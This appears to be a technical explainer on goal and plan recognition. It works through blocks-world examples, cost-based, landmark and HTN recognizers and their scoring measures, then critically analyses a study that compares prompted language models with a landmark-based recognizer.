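# Large language models as goal and plan recognizers compared with planning-based methods

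## What goal recognition is and how it is scored

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from some of its actions. The agent can be a person, a robot or a piece of software. The program that infers the goal, called the recognizer, works from an often incomplete record of the agent's behaviour. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, list crime prevention, care of the elderly, traffic monitoring and educational software among the uses of goal recognition.

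Since 2009, researchers have mostly built recognizers on planning software, which takes a formal description of an environment and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Large language models offer another approach. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes them as neural networks that learn from large text collections to generate text by predicting what comes next. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compares four language models with a planning-based recognizer. The language models received zero-shot prompts, which state the task and the case to solve but give no worked examples. This was the first systematic comparison of its kind, and it kept the problem definition that Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner had introduced to the planning literature in 2009.

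### The four parts of a problem

Formally, a goal recognition problem is a tuple ⟨Ξ, I, 𝒢, O⟩:

- Ξ is the domain model. It lists the facts that can hold in the environment and the actions an agent can take, with the conditions and consequences of each action.
- I is the initial state, the set of facts that hold before the agent does anything.
- 𝒢 = {G₁, …, Gₙ} is the list of candidate goals. Each candidate is a set of facts that must all hold at the end.
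- O = ⟨a₁, …, aₖ⟩ is the sequence of observations, the actions that the recognizer sees, in order.

One of the candidates is the true goal, G*, which the recognizer is not given. The recognizer typically gives each candidate a score or probability and returns the one with the highest, or several if they tie. Ideally it returns only G*. *Landmark Based GoalRecognition*, a public recognizer program, takes one file for each of the definition's four parts and a fifth that holds the correct answer.

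The candidate list makes the task much easier than guessing someone's goal in everyday life, because the recognizer never has to come up with a goal itself. According to *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition*, by Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, most approaches assume that the true goal is on the list. The survey also separates cases by what the agent knows. In keyhole recognition, a common setting, the agent is unaware of the recognizer, so the recognizer can ignore the possibility that the agent is signalling or hiding its intentions.

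### Blocks world and one action in PDDL

Planning researchers usually write the domain model in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A simple example is blocks world, a toy domain with some blocks, a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning* (Serina, Chiari and colleagues, 2025) describes it with four actions. Pick-up takes a block from the table, Put-down returns it there, Stack sets the held block on top of another, and Unstack lifts a block off the one below. There are five kinds of fact: one block is on another, a block is on the table, a block is clear (nothing sits on it), the hand holds a block, and the hand is empty. Four blocks give 25 possible facts.

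In PDDL, the Stack action looks like this. Apart from names and order, the code matches the definition in *Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation* (2025).

```
(:action stack
  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect       (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
                     (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The parameters ?x and ?y are placeholders for blocks. Filling them with B and A gives the specific action Stack B A. The precondition lists what must be true before the agent can act: the hand holds B, and A is clear. The effect lists what changes. Three facts become true (B is on A, B is clear, the hand is empty) and the two facts behind "not" become false, since the hand no longer holds B and A now has a block on it. Everything else stays as it was. If s is the set of facts true before an action a, the set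 afterwards is

s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

where Del(a) contains the facts that a makes false and Add(a) the facts that it makes true. A plan for a goal is a sequence of actions in which every precondition holds when its turn comes and the goal's facts all hold at the end.

### A four-block example

The following problem is adapted from Serina and colleagues. Block A sits on block C, while B, C and D stand on the table. There are two candidate goals:

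- Goal 1: B is on A, and D is on C.
- Goal 2: D is on A, and B is on C.

The agent then reaches goal 1 in six actions: Unstack A C, Put-down A, Pick-up B, Stack B A, Pick-up D, Stack D C.

Both goals need C clear, so A has to come off C, and the table is the obvious place to put it. Both goals also need B to move. After Pick-up B, the agent is three actions away from either goal, for a total of six. For goal 1 it still has to stack B on A, pick up D and stack D on C. For goal 2 it still has to stack B on C, pick up D and stack D on A. The first three actions therefore favour neither goal, and naming only one of them at this point would be a guess.

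The fourth action, Stack B A, points to goal 1 because it makes half of that goal true. Goal 2 is still possible, but an agent pursuing it would have to take B off A again, and a sensible agent would not have put it there. Inferring goal 1 therefore assumes that the agent is reasonably efficient, and planning-based recognizers turn that assumption into a calculation of costs.

The example also shows how goal recognition differs from plan recognition, which involves identifying the agent's whole plan, including steps the recognizer did not see. Goal 1 has two equally short plans, because the agent may place B before D or D before B. Someone who sees only Stack D C can name the goal with some confidence without knowing which block the agent placed first. The two tasks are still closely related, and Amado and colleagues say that researchers can adapt many goal recognition methods to plan recognition.

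### Offline and online recognition

In offline recognition, the recognizer infers the goal once, after the agent has finished. The trace it receives keeps the actions in order, but actions may be missing anywhere, and the gaps are not marked. If the recognizer sees k of the m actions in the full plan ⟨a₁, …, aₘ⟩, the observability is 100 · k/m percent. For the six actions above, a trace at 50% observability might be Unstack A C, Pick-up B, Pick-up D, which leaves the two goals tied. A trace containing only Stack D C has about 17% observability but points clearly to goal 1, so which actions are observed can matter more than how many.

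Online recognition happens while the agent is still acting. Serina and colleagues assume a trace without gaps that grows by one action at a time, so the recognizer always has a prefix of the plan. It gives a new answer after each action without knowing whether that action is the last. They want the recognizer to settle on the true goal as early as possible and to be fast, because an answer that takes a minute to compute may arrive after the agent, such as an intruder in a computer network, has moved on. In the four-block example, a good online recognizer returns both goals after each of the first three actions and only goal 1 from the fourth onward.

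Gusmão and colleagues tested offline recognition at several levels of observability. Their traces have gaps, but every recorded action is one the agent took. Noisy observations, which include actions the agent never performed, are a separate problem.

### Accuracy, spread and precision

Because a recognizer may return several goals, a simple count of right answers is not enough. Researchers use three measures.

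Accuracy is the share of problems in which the true goal is among the goals returned. Some older planning papers call it quality, or Q. Spread is the average number of goals returned per problem. Precision is the average score across problems, where a problem scores one divided by the number of goals returned if the true goal is among them, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a recognizer faces four problems, each with five candidate goals, and answers as follows.

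| Problem | Goals returned | True goal included | Precision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 0.25 |

Its accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. Its spread is (1 + 2 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2. Its precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.25)/4, or about 44%.

A recognizer that ignores the observations and always returns all five candidates has an accuracy of 100%, because the true goal is always among them, but its spread is 5 and its precision is 20%. Gusmão and colleagues therefore report precision as well. In earlier work on planning-based recognizers, Pereira and colleagues reported accuracy, spread and running time.

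Precision also has the advantage of a fixed baseline. A recognizer that picks k of n candidates at random includes the true goal with probability k/n and scores a precision of 1/k when it does, so its expected precision is 1/n whatever k is. The baseline is therefore 20% with five candidates and 5% with twenty. Returning more goals raises a random guesser's expected accuracy but not its expected precision.

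This score can also fail to distinguish a recognizer that reports ambiguity from one that guesses. After the first three actions in the four-block example, the right answer is "either". A recognizer that returns both goals scores 0.5, and one that picks a single goal at random also scores 0.5 on average. Accuracy (100% against 50%) and spread (2 against 1) distinguish the two, which is a reason to read the three figures together. A spread close to 1 doesn't prove that a recognizer is decisive, because any cases where it returns no goal count as zeros and pull the average down, even below 1.

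### The public benchmark

Gusmão and colleagues drew their problems from a collection that Ramon Fraga Pereira and Felipe Meneguzzi published in 2017. It covers 15 planning domains. Besides blocks world there are domains in which the agent moves packages by truck and aeroplane, runs a lift, pushes boxes through a walled grid, or breaks into servers. (Meneguzzi is also a co-author of the 2026 comparison and of the landmark-based recognizer that serves as its baseline.)

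Pereira and colleagues began the collection with several hundred problems in six domains from Ramírez and Geffner. They added larger problems and used standard planners such as Fast Downward to produce datasets for nine more domains. The plans, only some of which are as short as possible, run from 5 to 83 actions, in environments that offer between 158 and 3,258 distinct actions. Planners therefore generated much of the behaviour in the benchmark, which is convenient for testing, but a person might act differently in the same situation.

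Pereira and Meneguzzi created partial observations by keeping each action of the full plan with a probability of 10, 30, 50 or 70%, called the level of observability. They repeated the draw up to three times per plan and discarded duplicates. At 100% the recognizer receives every action, so each plan yields only one problem, and most domains have fewer problems at full observability than at the lower levels. The collection also has noisy versions of some problems.

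Randomly removing actions limits how well any recognizer can do. In the four-block example, only the two Stack actions distinguish the goals. At 50% observability, each is removed with probability one half, so in a quarter of the draws both are missing and the goals are tied. This happens in 9% of draws at 70% observability and in almost half at 30%. At low observability, the best possible precision can therefore be well below 100%, so a fair test compares recognizers with each other on the same traces.

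Gusmão and colleagues used four of the 15 domains, because running commercial language models on all 15 would have cost too much. In Campus, the recognizer infers what a student is doing from their movements around a university. In Driverlog, drivers walk between places and trucks carry packages. In Dock-Worker Robots, cranes and robots move containers into a required order.

| Domain | Candidate goals (average) | Actions in the full plan (average) | Problems at each partial level | Problems at 100% |
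|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 2.0 | 5.4 | 15 | 15 |
| Blocks world | 20.3 | 14.5 | 246 | 92 |
| Driverlog | 7.1 | 21.7 | 84 | 28 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 7.3 | 51.9 | 84 | 28 |

A single average hides differences between the domains. Blocks world has more than half of the problems, so it dominates any combined result for the four domains, while Campus has so few that a single problem shifts its accuracy by almost seven percentage points. The candidate lists also differ in length, so random guessing has a precision of about 5% in blocks world and 50% in Campus. The amount of evidence differs even at the same observability level. At 10%, the recognizer sees one action in Campus and an average of nearly six in Dock-Worker Robots.

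## How planning-based recognisers infer a goal

Inferring goal 1 in the four-block example assumed that the agent was reasonably efficient. Planning-based recognizers apply the same reasoning to every candidate goal, using plans that software generates from the domain model. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) introduced this approach. Earlier recognizers mostly matched observations against a handmade library of plans.

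One of the two main methods, cost-based recognition, compares the lowest-cost plans that contain the observations with the lowest-cost plans that don't. The other, landmark recognition, counts how many of a goal's unavoidable steps the agent has already completed.

### Cost-based recognition

An optimal plan for a goal is usually one with the fewest actions. In the 2009 version, a goal stays on the list if at least one of its optimal plans contains all the observations in order. After three actions of the four-block example, both goals stay, because each has a six-action plan that contains all three. After Stack B A, the shortest plan for goal 2 that fits the observations takes eight actions instead of six, so the recognizer drops goal 2.

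This filter fails when the agent wastes even one step. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) gives the example of an agent that wanders across an 11 × 11 grid towards one of six possible destinations. The agent's path is not part of any shortest route to any of the six, so the 2009 method rejects them all, including the true one. The 2010 method keeps every goal and gives each a probability.

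It computes two costs for each goal G:

- c(G, O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains all the observations in order.
- c(G, ¬O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not.

The difference is Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O), and the probability of the observations given the goal is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ))

If Δ is negative, an agent with goal G would have to go out of its way to avoid the observed actions, so they are what one would expect to see. If Δ is positive, the observed actions are themselves the detour. The positive constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. The formula follows from assuming that the odds of seeing O rather than not seeing it are exp(−β · Δ). Bayes' rule then combines the result with P(G), the probability of the goal before any observation:

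P(G | O) = P(O | G) · P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) · P(G′)

where the sum runs over all candidate goals G′.

The 2010 method also considers plans that avoid the observations, so it can separate goals that tie under the 2009 test. Suppose an agent that moves only horizontally and vertically starts by going up. One destination is directly above it, and two others are above it but off to the sides. Going up first doesn't lengthen the route to any of the three, so all of them pass the 2009 test. But an agent heading for a side destination could also have started sideways without a detour, while one heading straight up could not. The 2010 method therefore ranks the destination directly above highest.

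### The four-block example in numbers

The table applies the formula to the four-block example with β = 1 and equal prior probabilities.

| Actions seen | Goal | c(G, O) | c(G, ¬O) | Δ | P(O given G) | P(G given O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
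| 6 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The least obvious number is the 8 for goal 1 after four actions. Goal 1 has two six-action plans, and both contain Unstack A C, Put-down A, Pick-up B and Stack B A in that order. A plan that avoids this sequence must be longer, and since the hand is empty at the start and at the end, the next possible length is eight. One such plan never puts A on the table:

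1. Unstack A C
2. Stack A B
3. Pick-up D
4. Stack D C
5. Unstack A B
6. Stack A D
7. Pick-up B
8. Stack B A

The result is a single tower with B on A, A on D and D on C. It satisfies goal 1, which requires B on A and D on C but doesn't specify what A stands on.

After all six actions, P(O | G) for goal 1 falls to 0.50, because the agent could have placed D before B without taking any extra actions. Goal 1 still becomes nearly certain, because its probability depends on how P(O | G) compares across the goals, and the same six actions would be a very long detour on the way to goal 2.

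With equal priors, β affects the confidence but not the ranking. After four actions, goal 1 has a probability of 0.73 with β = 0.5 and 0.98 with β = 2. Unequal priors can change the ranking. If goal 2 had a prior probability of 0.9, it would still be slightly ahead after Stack B A, at 0.55.

### Getting the costs from a planner

An ordinary planner has no input for observations, so Ramírez and Geffner put them into the planning problem itself. They add one new fact, or flag, for each observed action. In the example, Unstack A C raises flag 1, Put-down A raises flag 2 only if flag 1 is already up, and the remaining two actions follow the same rule. At the end of a plan, flag 4 is up exactly when the plan contains all four actions in order. The planner finds c(G, O) by solving for the goal plus "flag 4 is up", and c(G, ¬O) by solving for the goal plus "flag 4 is not up".

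This takes two planner runs per candidate goal, or 40 runs for 20 goals. Ramírez and Geffner measured the running time and accuracy on a version of blocks world in which the agent spells one of 20 words with six lettered blocks. With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, the true goal was always among the most likely ones, but each problem took between 20 and 35 minutes. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but its accuracy was 0% at 10% observability and 73% with every action visible. Δ is often only a few steps, so a planner can reverse the ranking if it returns a plan that is two or three steps too long. When the planner kept improving its plans for four minutes, accuracy was 100% at 30% observability and above.

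Even exact costs don't guarantee that the true goal ranks first. If the true goal has plans of equal cost with and without the observations, but avoiding them would cost more under another goal, the other goal gets the higher probability. The formula is also an approximation, because it considers only the lowest-cost plan that contains the observations and the lowest-cost plan that avoids them. Suppose a goal has four lowest-cost plans, one of which contains the observations. An agent choosing among them at random would produce the observations a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a probability of one half.

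The 2009 paper had already offered a faster, approximate method. It computes a relaxed plan for each goal, which is a plan for a simplified world where actions never make facts false. The recognizer returns the goals whose relaxed plans include the most observed actions. In tests on four domains, Ramírez and Geffner found that this took less than a second per problem, compared with 2 to 39 minutes for the exact method. The two methods returned nearly the same goals in grid navigation, but in blocks world their answers overlapped by 74 to 94%, depending on the share of actions observed.

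### Landmark recognition

A landmark for a goal is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that achieves the goal, or an action that every such plan must include. In the four-block example, goal 1 has five action landmarks: Unstack A C, Pick-up B, Stack B A, Pick-up D and Stack D C. Put-down A is not one of them, because the eight-action plan above omits it. Goal 2 also has five: Unstack A C, Pick-up B, Stack B C, Pick-up D and Stack D A.

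Counting completed landmarks gives the right answer here. After three actions the agent has completed Unstack A C and Pick-up B, so both goals have 2/5 of their landmarks completed. Stack B A then raises goal 1 to 3/5 and leaves goal 2 at 2/5.

The recognizer of Pereira and colleagues, which Gusmão and colleagues later compared with language models, refines this idea and works with facts instead of actions. Finding every landmark is in theory as hard as planning itself, so it uses an existing algorithm that finds some of them quickly:

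1. Build a relaxed version of the problem, in which actions never make facts false, and add reachable facts layer by layer until all the goal's facts appear.
2. Work backwards from the goal. If every action that can produce a landmark shares a precondition, that precondition is a possible landmark. Only Stack D C can put D on C, for example, so the hand must at some point hold D while C is clear.
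3. Test each possible landmark by removing all the actions that produce it. If even the relaxed problem now has no solution, every real plan needs that fact.

The recognizer then counts a landmark as achieved if it holds in the initial state or appears in the preconditions or positive effects of an observed action. It also uses the order of landmarks to infer earlier ones that were not observed. If an agent must pass through places A, B and C in that order and is observed arriving at C, the recognizer counts A and B as achieved too.

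The goal completion score is the average progress over the facts that make up the goal:

h_gc(G) = (1 / |G|) · Σ (achieved landmarks of g / all landmarks of g)

where the sum runs over the facts g in G, and |G| is their number. Pereira and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that is building one of the towers RED, BED or SAD from lettered blocks. The recognizer sees only two actions: the agent takes E off A and stacks it on D. RED consists of four facts. "R is clear" has 1 of 1 landmarks, "E is on D" has 3 of 3, "R is on E" has 1 of 3 and "D is on the table" has 1 of 3. The average is about 0.67. BED scores 0.54 and SAD 0.58, so the recognizer returns RED.

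In this score, a landmark that all the candidates share counts as much as one that belongs to a single goal. The uniqueness score corrects this by giving each landmark L a weight:

u(L) = 1 / (number of candidate goals that have L as a landmark)

h_uniq(G) = (sum of u(L) over achieved landmarks of G) / (sum of u(L) over all landmarks of G)

In the tower example, RED now gets 0.58, BED 0.42 and SAD 0.44. The same weighting works on the action landmarks of the four-block example. The three actions that both goals need have weight 1/2, and the two Stack actions of each goal have weight 1. After four actions, goal 1 scores 2/3.5, or 0.57, and goal 2 scores 1/3.5, or 0.29. The weighting raises the ratio between the two scores from 3:2 to 2:1.

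Neither score is a probability. The recognizer returns the goal with the highest score, along with any others that score within a threshold θ of it. A higher θ makes the recognizer more likely to return the true goal, but also increases the spread, which is the number of goals returned.

### Speed and guarantees

The landmark method needs no planner runs. It extracts the landmarks of each goal once, then counts how many have been achieved. Pereira and colleagues compared it with both of Ramírez and Geffner's methods on the 15-domain benchmark, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem. The table gives their results for two domains at 50% observability.

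| Domain | Method | Time (seconds) | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | Goal completion, θ = 0 | 0.18 | 65.1% | 1.09 |
| Blocks world | Goal completion, θ = 20% | 0.20 | 98.7% | 6.11 |
| Blocks world | Relaxed plans (2009) | 2.5 | 97.9% | 2.63 |
| Blocks world | Cost difference (2010) | 1,284 | 84.1% | 7.24 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | Goal completion, θ = 0 | 0.56 | 66.6% | 1.00 |
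| Dock-Worker Robots | Goal completion, θ = 20% | 0.58 | 100% | 3.92 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | Relaxed plans (2009) | 4.5 | 72.6% | 2.27 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | Cost difference (2010) | 1,502 | 33.3% | 2.01 |

The difference in speed is clear, but timeouts probably explain much of the 2010 method's poor accuracy, since its average times exceed the time limit in both domains. In blocks world, the relaxed-plan method is nearly as accurate as the landmark method with θ = 20% and returns fewer than half as many goals. It does worse on the long plans of Dock-Worker Robots, where its accuracy falls as observability rises, from 83% at 10% observability to 68% with every action visible.

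The landmark method performs worst when few actions are observed. In blocks world at 10% observability and θ = 0, its answer included the true goal in only 40% of problems, because one or two observed actions often contain no informative landmark. Pereira and colleagues name observability of 30% or less as the method's main limitation. They also used landmarks to shorten the list of candidate goals before running a cost-based recognizer. This saved time but sometimes removed the true goal from the list.

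The methods also have different guarantees. If the agent follows an optimal plan and the recognizer computes exact plan costs, the 2009 test never drops the true goal. The 2010 method gives up that guarantee to handle inefficient agents. Pereira and colleagues proved that, when every action is visible and there is no noise, the true goal always has the highest goal completion score, though others may tie with it. This holds even for inefficient plans, because they must also pass every landmark. The proof doesn't cover traces with missing actions or candidate lists in which one goal is part of another, such as "B is on A" and "B is on A and D is on C".

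### Estimating costs with linear programming

*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) keeps the comparison of costs but avoids the search for plans. Its linear program has a variable for the number of times each action occurs, and minimises the total cost subject to conditions that every real plan meets. For instance, a landmark action must occur at least once. The observations add further conditions. The program can be solved quickly because it ignores the order of the actions and allows fractional counts. The result is a lower bound on the true cost.

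A small version of this method works on the four-block example after four actions. With only the landmark conditions, both goals have a lower bound of 5. Also requiring the four observed actions raises the bound to 6 for goal 1, by adding Put-down A, and to 7 for goal 2, by adding Put-down A and Stack B A. Goal 1 has the smaller increase, so it is the inferred goal.

These bounds are still too low, since the true costs with the observations are 6 and 8. If we add the condition that the hand must pick up blocks exactly as often as it releases them, the bounds without observations rise to 6 for both goals, and those with observations become 6 and 8. An advantage of the method is that adding correct conditions never makes a lower bound worse. Meneguzzi and colleagues also allow for noise by assuming a maximum share of false observations.

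### Recognition with task hierarchies

The methods described so far treat a plan as a flat sequence of actions. A hierarchical task network (HTN) also describes how large tasks break down into smaller ones. For example, "make soup" might consist of picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. The candidate goals are then tasks at the top of the hierarchy instead of sets of facts. HTN models can express rules that basic PDDL models cannot, such as a requirement that one action occur exactly as often as another.

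*Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) adds an artificial task above all the candidate goals, which the planner can break down into any one of them. It also changes the model so that every solution must contain the observations. A single planner run then finds both a goal and a complete plan that explains what the agent did, so the method recognizes plans as well as goals. It doesn't require the agent to act efficiently, but it returns only one explanation and doesn't rank the alternatives.

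*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first probabilistic version. It models the observations as coming from three random steps. The agent breaks its goal down into actions, carries them out in some possible order, and the recognizer sees some or all of the actions completed so far. Summing over all possible plans would take too long, so the recognizer uses two planner runs per goal, as in the 2010 method. It divides the probability of a plan that fits the observations by the probability of a plan found without that restriction. To limit the number of runs, it does this only for a few promising goals, five in the main experiment.

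That experiment used a kitchen domain with more than 1,000 possible meals, and the recognizers were given the first part of each plan without gaps. After 20% of the plan, the new recognizer's top answer was right in 10.5% of problems, against 6.0% for the 2018 recognizer. After 80%, the 2018 recognizer led by 91.5% to 80.3%. Zhang and colleagues point out that planners had generated the test plans to minimize cost, which favours recognizers that use only cost. They also report larger gains for their recognizer's top three or five answers, but that comparison is uneven because the 2018 recognizer gives only one. The new method took about 24 seconds per problem and the old one about 5.

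### What these methods need

All these recognizers need a correct model of the domain and the initial state. If the model leaves out a possible action, the planner may overestimate a cost, or the extraction algorithm may find a landmark that the real agent can avoid. An HTN model must also include how the agent carries out its tasks. The 2026 recognizer allows for actions outside the hierarchy in theory, but it lacked a planner that could handle them. Most of these methods also assume that each action always has the same effects.

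Planning-based recognizers also need a candidate list that contains the true goal. If the true goal is missing, they can return a wrong goal with high confidence, because the probabilities in Bayes' rule add up to one over the list and some listed goal always has the highest landmark score.

Cost-based methods also require the agent to be roughly efficient. They can tolerate some waste, but they treat every extra step towards a goal as evidence against that goal. Their results will therefore be misleading if the agent often takes detours for reasons outside the model, such as habit or curiosity. Landmark methods depend less on efficiency, although a wandering agent can still pass landmarks of goals it isn't pursuing.

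## Prompted language models against a landmark recogniser

A prompted recognizer is a general language model that receives a goal recognition problem as text, without any training for the task. It still needs the domain model, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observations, but it doesn't need a planner or an algorithm that extracts landmarks. In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues tested four language models in this role against the landmark recognizer.

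### Why recognition might be easier than planning

Language models have recently become good at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several models 360 newly generated planning tasks from eight domains and checked every plan with validation software. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, and the older GPT-4.1 solved 20.

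Gusmão and colleagues argue that goal recognition should suit language models even better than planning does. A planner has to produce a long sequence of actions, each of which must be possible after the ones before it. A recognizer is given the agent's actions and only has to judge how well they fit each candidate goal. In their view, language models are more reliable at this kind of judgement, which draws on general knowledge, than at producing valid plans.

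General knowledge about a domain should therefore be enough for a model to compete with a landmark recogniser when few actions are visible. As more actions become visible, accuracy should keep improving only for models that use them to update their predictions, and should stay about the same for models that rely on general knowledge alone.

There are reasons to doubt the argument. The 2009 and 2010 methods solve goal recognition by turning it into planning problems, and Gusmão and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it no easier than planning. Judging a trace with gaps also involves some planning. If the only visible action in the four-block example is Stack D C, the recognizer has to infer that the agent first moved A off C. To compare the goals by cost, it also needs a rough estimate of the length of each goal's shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues accepted valid plans of any length,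 and they note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest.

Recognition is therefore harder when fewer actions are observed. A recognizer given every action can apply them in order to the initial state and check which candidate goal holds at the end, but one given only a tenth of them has to infer most of the plan.

### The prompt

The prompt first gives the model the role of an expert in goal recognition and describes the inputs. The prompt then instructs the model to score each candidate goal between 0 and 1 so that the scores sum to 1, list the goals that tie for the highest score, and explain its reasoning. The problem and a strict template for the answer follow.

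For the four-block example with half the actions visible, the last two parts would look roughly like this. This omits the PDDL domain, which comes first in the real prompt.

```
Problem
  objects:        A B C D
  initial state:  (on A C) (clear A) (ontable B) (clear B)
                  (ontable C) (ontable D) (clear D) (handempty)
  goal:           unknown

Candidate goals
  (on B A), (on D C)
  (on D A), (on B C)

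Observed actions, in order
  (unstack A C)
  (pick-up B)
  (pick-up D)

Answer format
  one line per candidate goal, with its score
  the goals that tie for the highest score
  an explanation
```

The right answer is a score of 0.5 for each goal, with both goals returned.

The scores resemble the probabilities from the 2010 cost-based method, but the evaluation uses only the highest-scoring goals. A model that gives the true goal 0.34 and a wrong goal 0.35 fails the problem. The results therefore don't measure whether the models' confidence was reasonable.

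The explanation comes after the scores so that a model gives its scores before justifying them. A model that answers directly therefore has no space to work through the actions first. This matters less for models that reason at length before answering, as GPT-OSS did.

More seriously, the prompt doesn't mention that actions may be missing. In the example above, the agent picks up B while it still seems to be holding A, and then picks up D as well, which would be impossible if the trace were complete. Some models detected such contradictions and either refused to answer or gave every goal the same score. The landmark recognizer avoids the problem because it only collects the facts that each observed action requires or makes true. Some of the models' errors on partial traces may therefore come from the instructions.

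### Models and problems

Gusmão and colleagues chose two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-4o as a compromise between cost and performance, and GPT-5.4 because it was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B, were open-weight models, which anyone can download. They have about 20 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single computer.

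Each of the four domains had a purpose. Blocks world is so common in writing about AI that unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a model's failure there. Campus has two candidate goals and short plans, so it tested minimum competence. Driverlog uses everyday logistics terms but has harder problems, and Dock-Worker Robots has very long plans.

The recognizers received 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100% of each plan's actions. Each of the four partial levels had 429 problems and full observability had 163, for a total of 1,879. The landmark recognizer ran with a threshold of zero, so it returned only the goals with the highest score.

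### Pooled results

The table combines the four domains and counts every problem equally.

| Recognizer | Observability | Accuracy | Precision | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 10% | 44.8% | 39.4% | 1.3 |
| Landmarks | 50% | 69.0% | 63.7% | 1.1 |
| Landmarks | 100% | 98.8% | 89.1% | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10% | 67.3% | 27.6% | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50% | 76.7% | 54.3% | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 96.9% | 94.2% | 1.3 |
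| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 47.3% | 14.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 45.5% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 78.5% | 66.3% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 44.3% | 16.4% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 44.8% | 32.1% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 10% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 50% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 100% | 24.5% | 23.9% | 0.3 |

For comparison, picking goals at random would give a precision of about 10% at the partial levels and 12% at full observability.

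GPT-OSS was the best of the language models at every level of observability, although it is small enough to run on one graphics card. GPT-5.4 improved only once most of the plan was visible. GPT-4o was no more accurate with every action visible than with a tenth of them. Qwen usually returned no usable answer, which explains why its spread was far below 1, so its results are weak evidence about its ability to infer goals.

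### Do the models match landmarks at 10% observability?

By accuracy alone, the prompted language models roughly match or beat the landmark recognizer. The landmark recognizer included the true goal in 192 of the 429 problems, GPT-4o in 190 and GPT-5.4 in 203, while GPT-OSS was far ahead. Gusmão and colleagues see GPT-4o's near tie with the landmark recognizer as support for their prediction that general knowledge is enough when evidence is sparse.

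But the language models returned between four and five goals on average, while the landmark recognizer returned 1.3. Precision corrects for this difference. The landmark recognizer has the highest precision at 39.4%, followed by GPT-OSS at 27.6%. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are only a few percentage points above random guessing.

Precision isn't entirely fair to the language models either, because it also penalizes a recognizer that correctly reports a tie. Ties are likely in blocks world at this level, where fewer than two actions are visible on average.

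A better test is to let the planning-based recognizers return more goals too. Pereira and colleagues did this in 2019 by using higher thresholds, on what appear to be the same problems, since the number of problems and the average trace lengths match in all four domains. The following table combines their results for 10% observability, again counting every problem equally, and adds the language models.

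| Recognizer | Spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, uniqueness score, θ = 10% | 2.6 | 58.4% |
| Relaxed plans (2009), after landmarks shorten the list | 2.9 | 66.1% |
| Landmarks, goal completion score, θ = 10% | 3.9 | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 47.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 67.3% |
| Landmarks, uniqueness score, θ = 20% | 4.9 | 74.4% |

When the landmark recognizer returned as many goals on average as GPT-OSS, it was right in 74% of problems, compared with 67% for GPT-OSS. The relaxed-plan method was nearly as accurate as GPT-OSS while returning two fewer goals per problem. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did much worse than a landmark recognizer that returned fewer goals. The claim that language models match or beat landmark recognizers at 10% observability therefore depends on comparing answers that list many goals with answers that list few.

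The one visible difference between the two sets of results is that the average Driverlog problem has 10.5 candidate goals in the 2019 figures and 7.1 in the 2026 figures. If the older problems really had longer lists of candidates, they were harder, so the difference wouldn't explain the landmark recognizer's lead.

GPT-OSS's result at this level also seems to leave out some problems. Its published averages for accuracy, precision and prompt length are consistent only if they cover 187 of the 246 blocks world problems. Gusmão and colleagues list all 246 and don't mention excluding any. The 59 missing problems had unusually long prompts, so they were probably among the larger ones.

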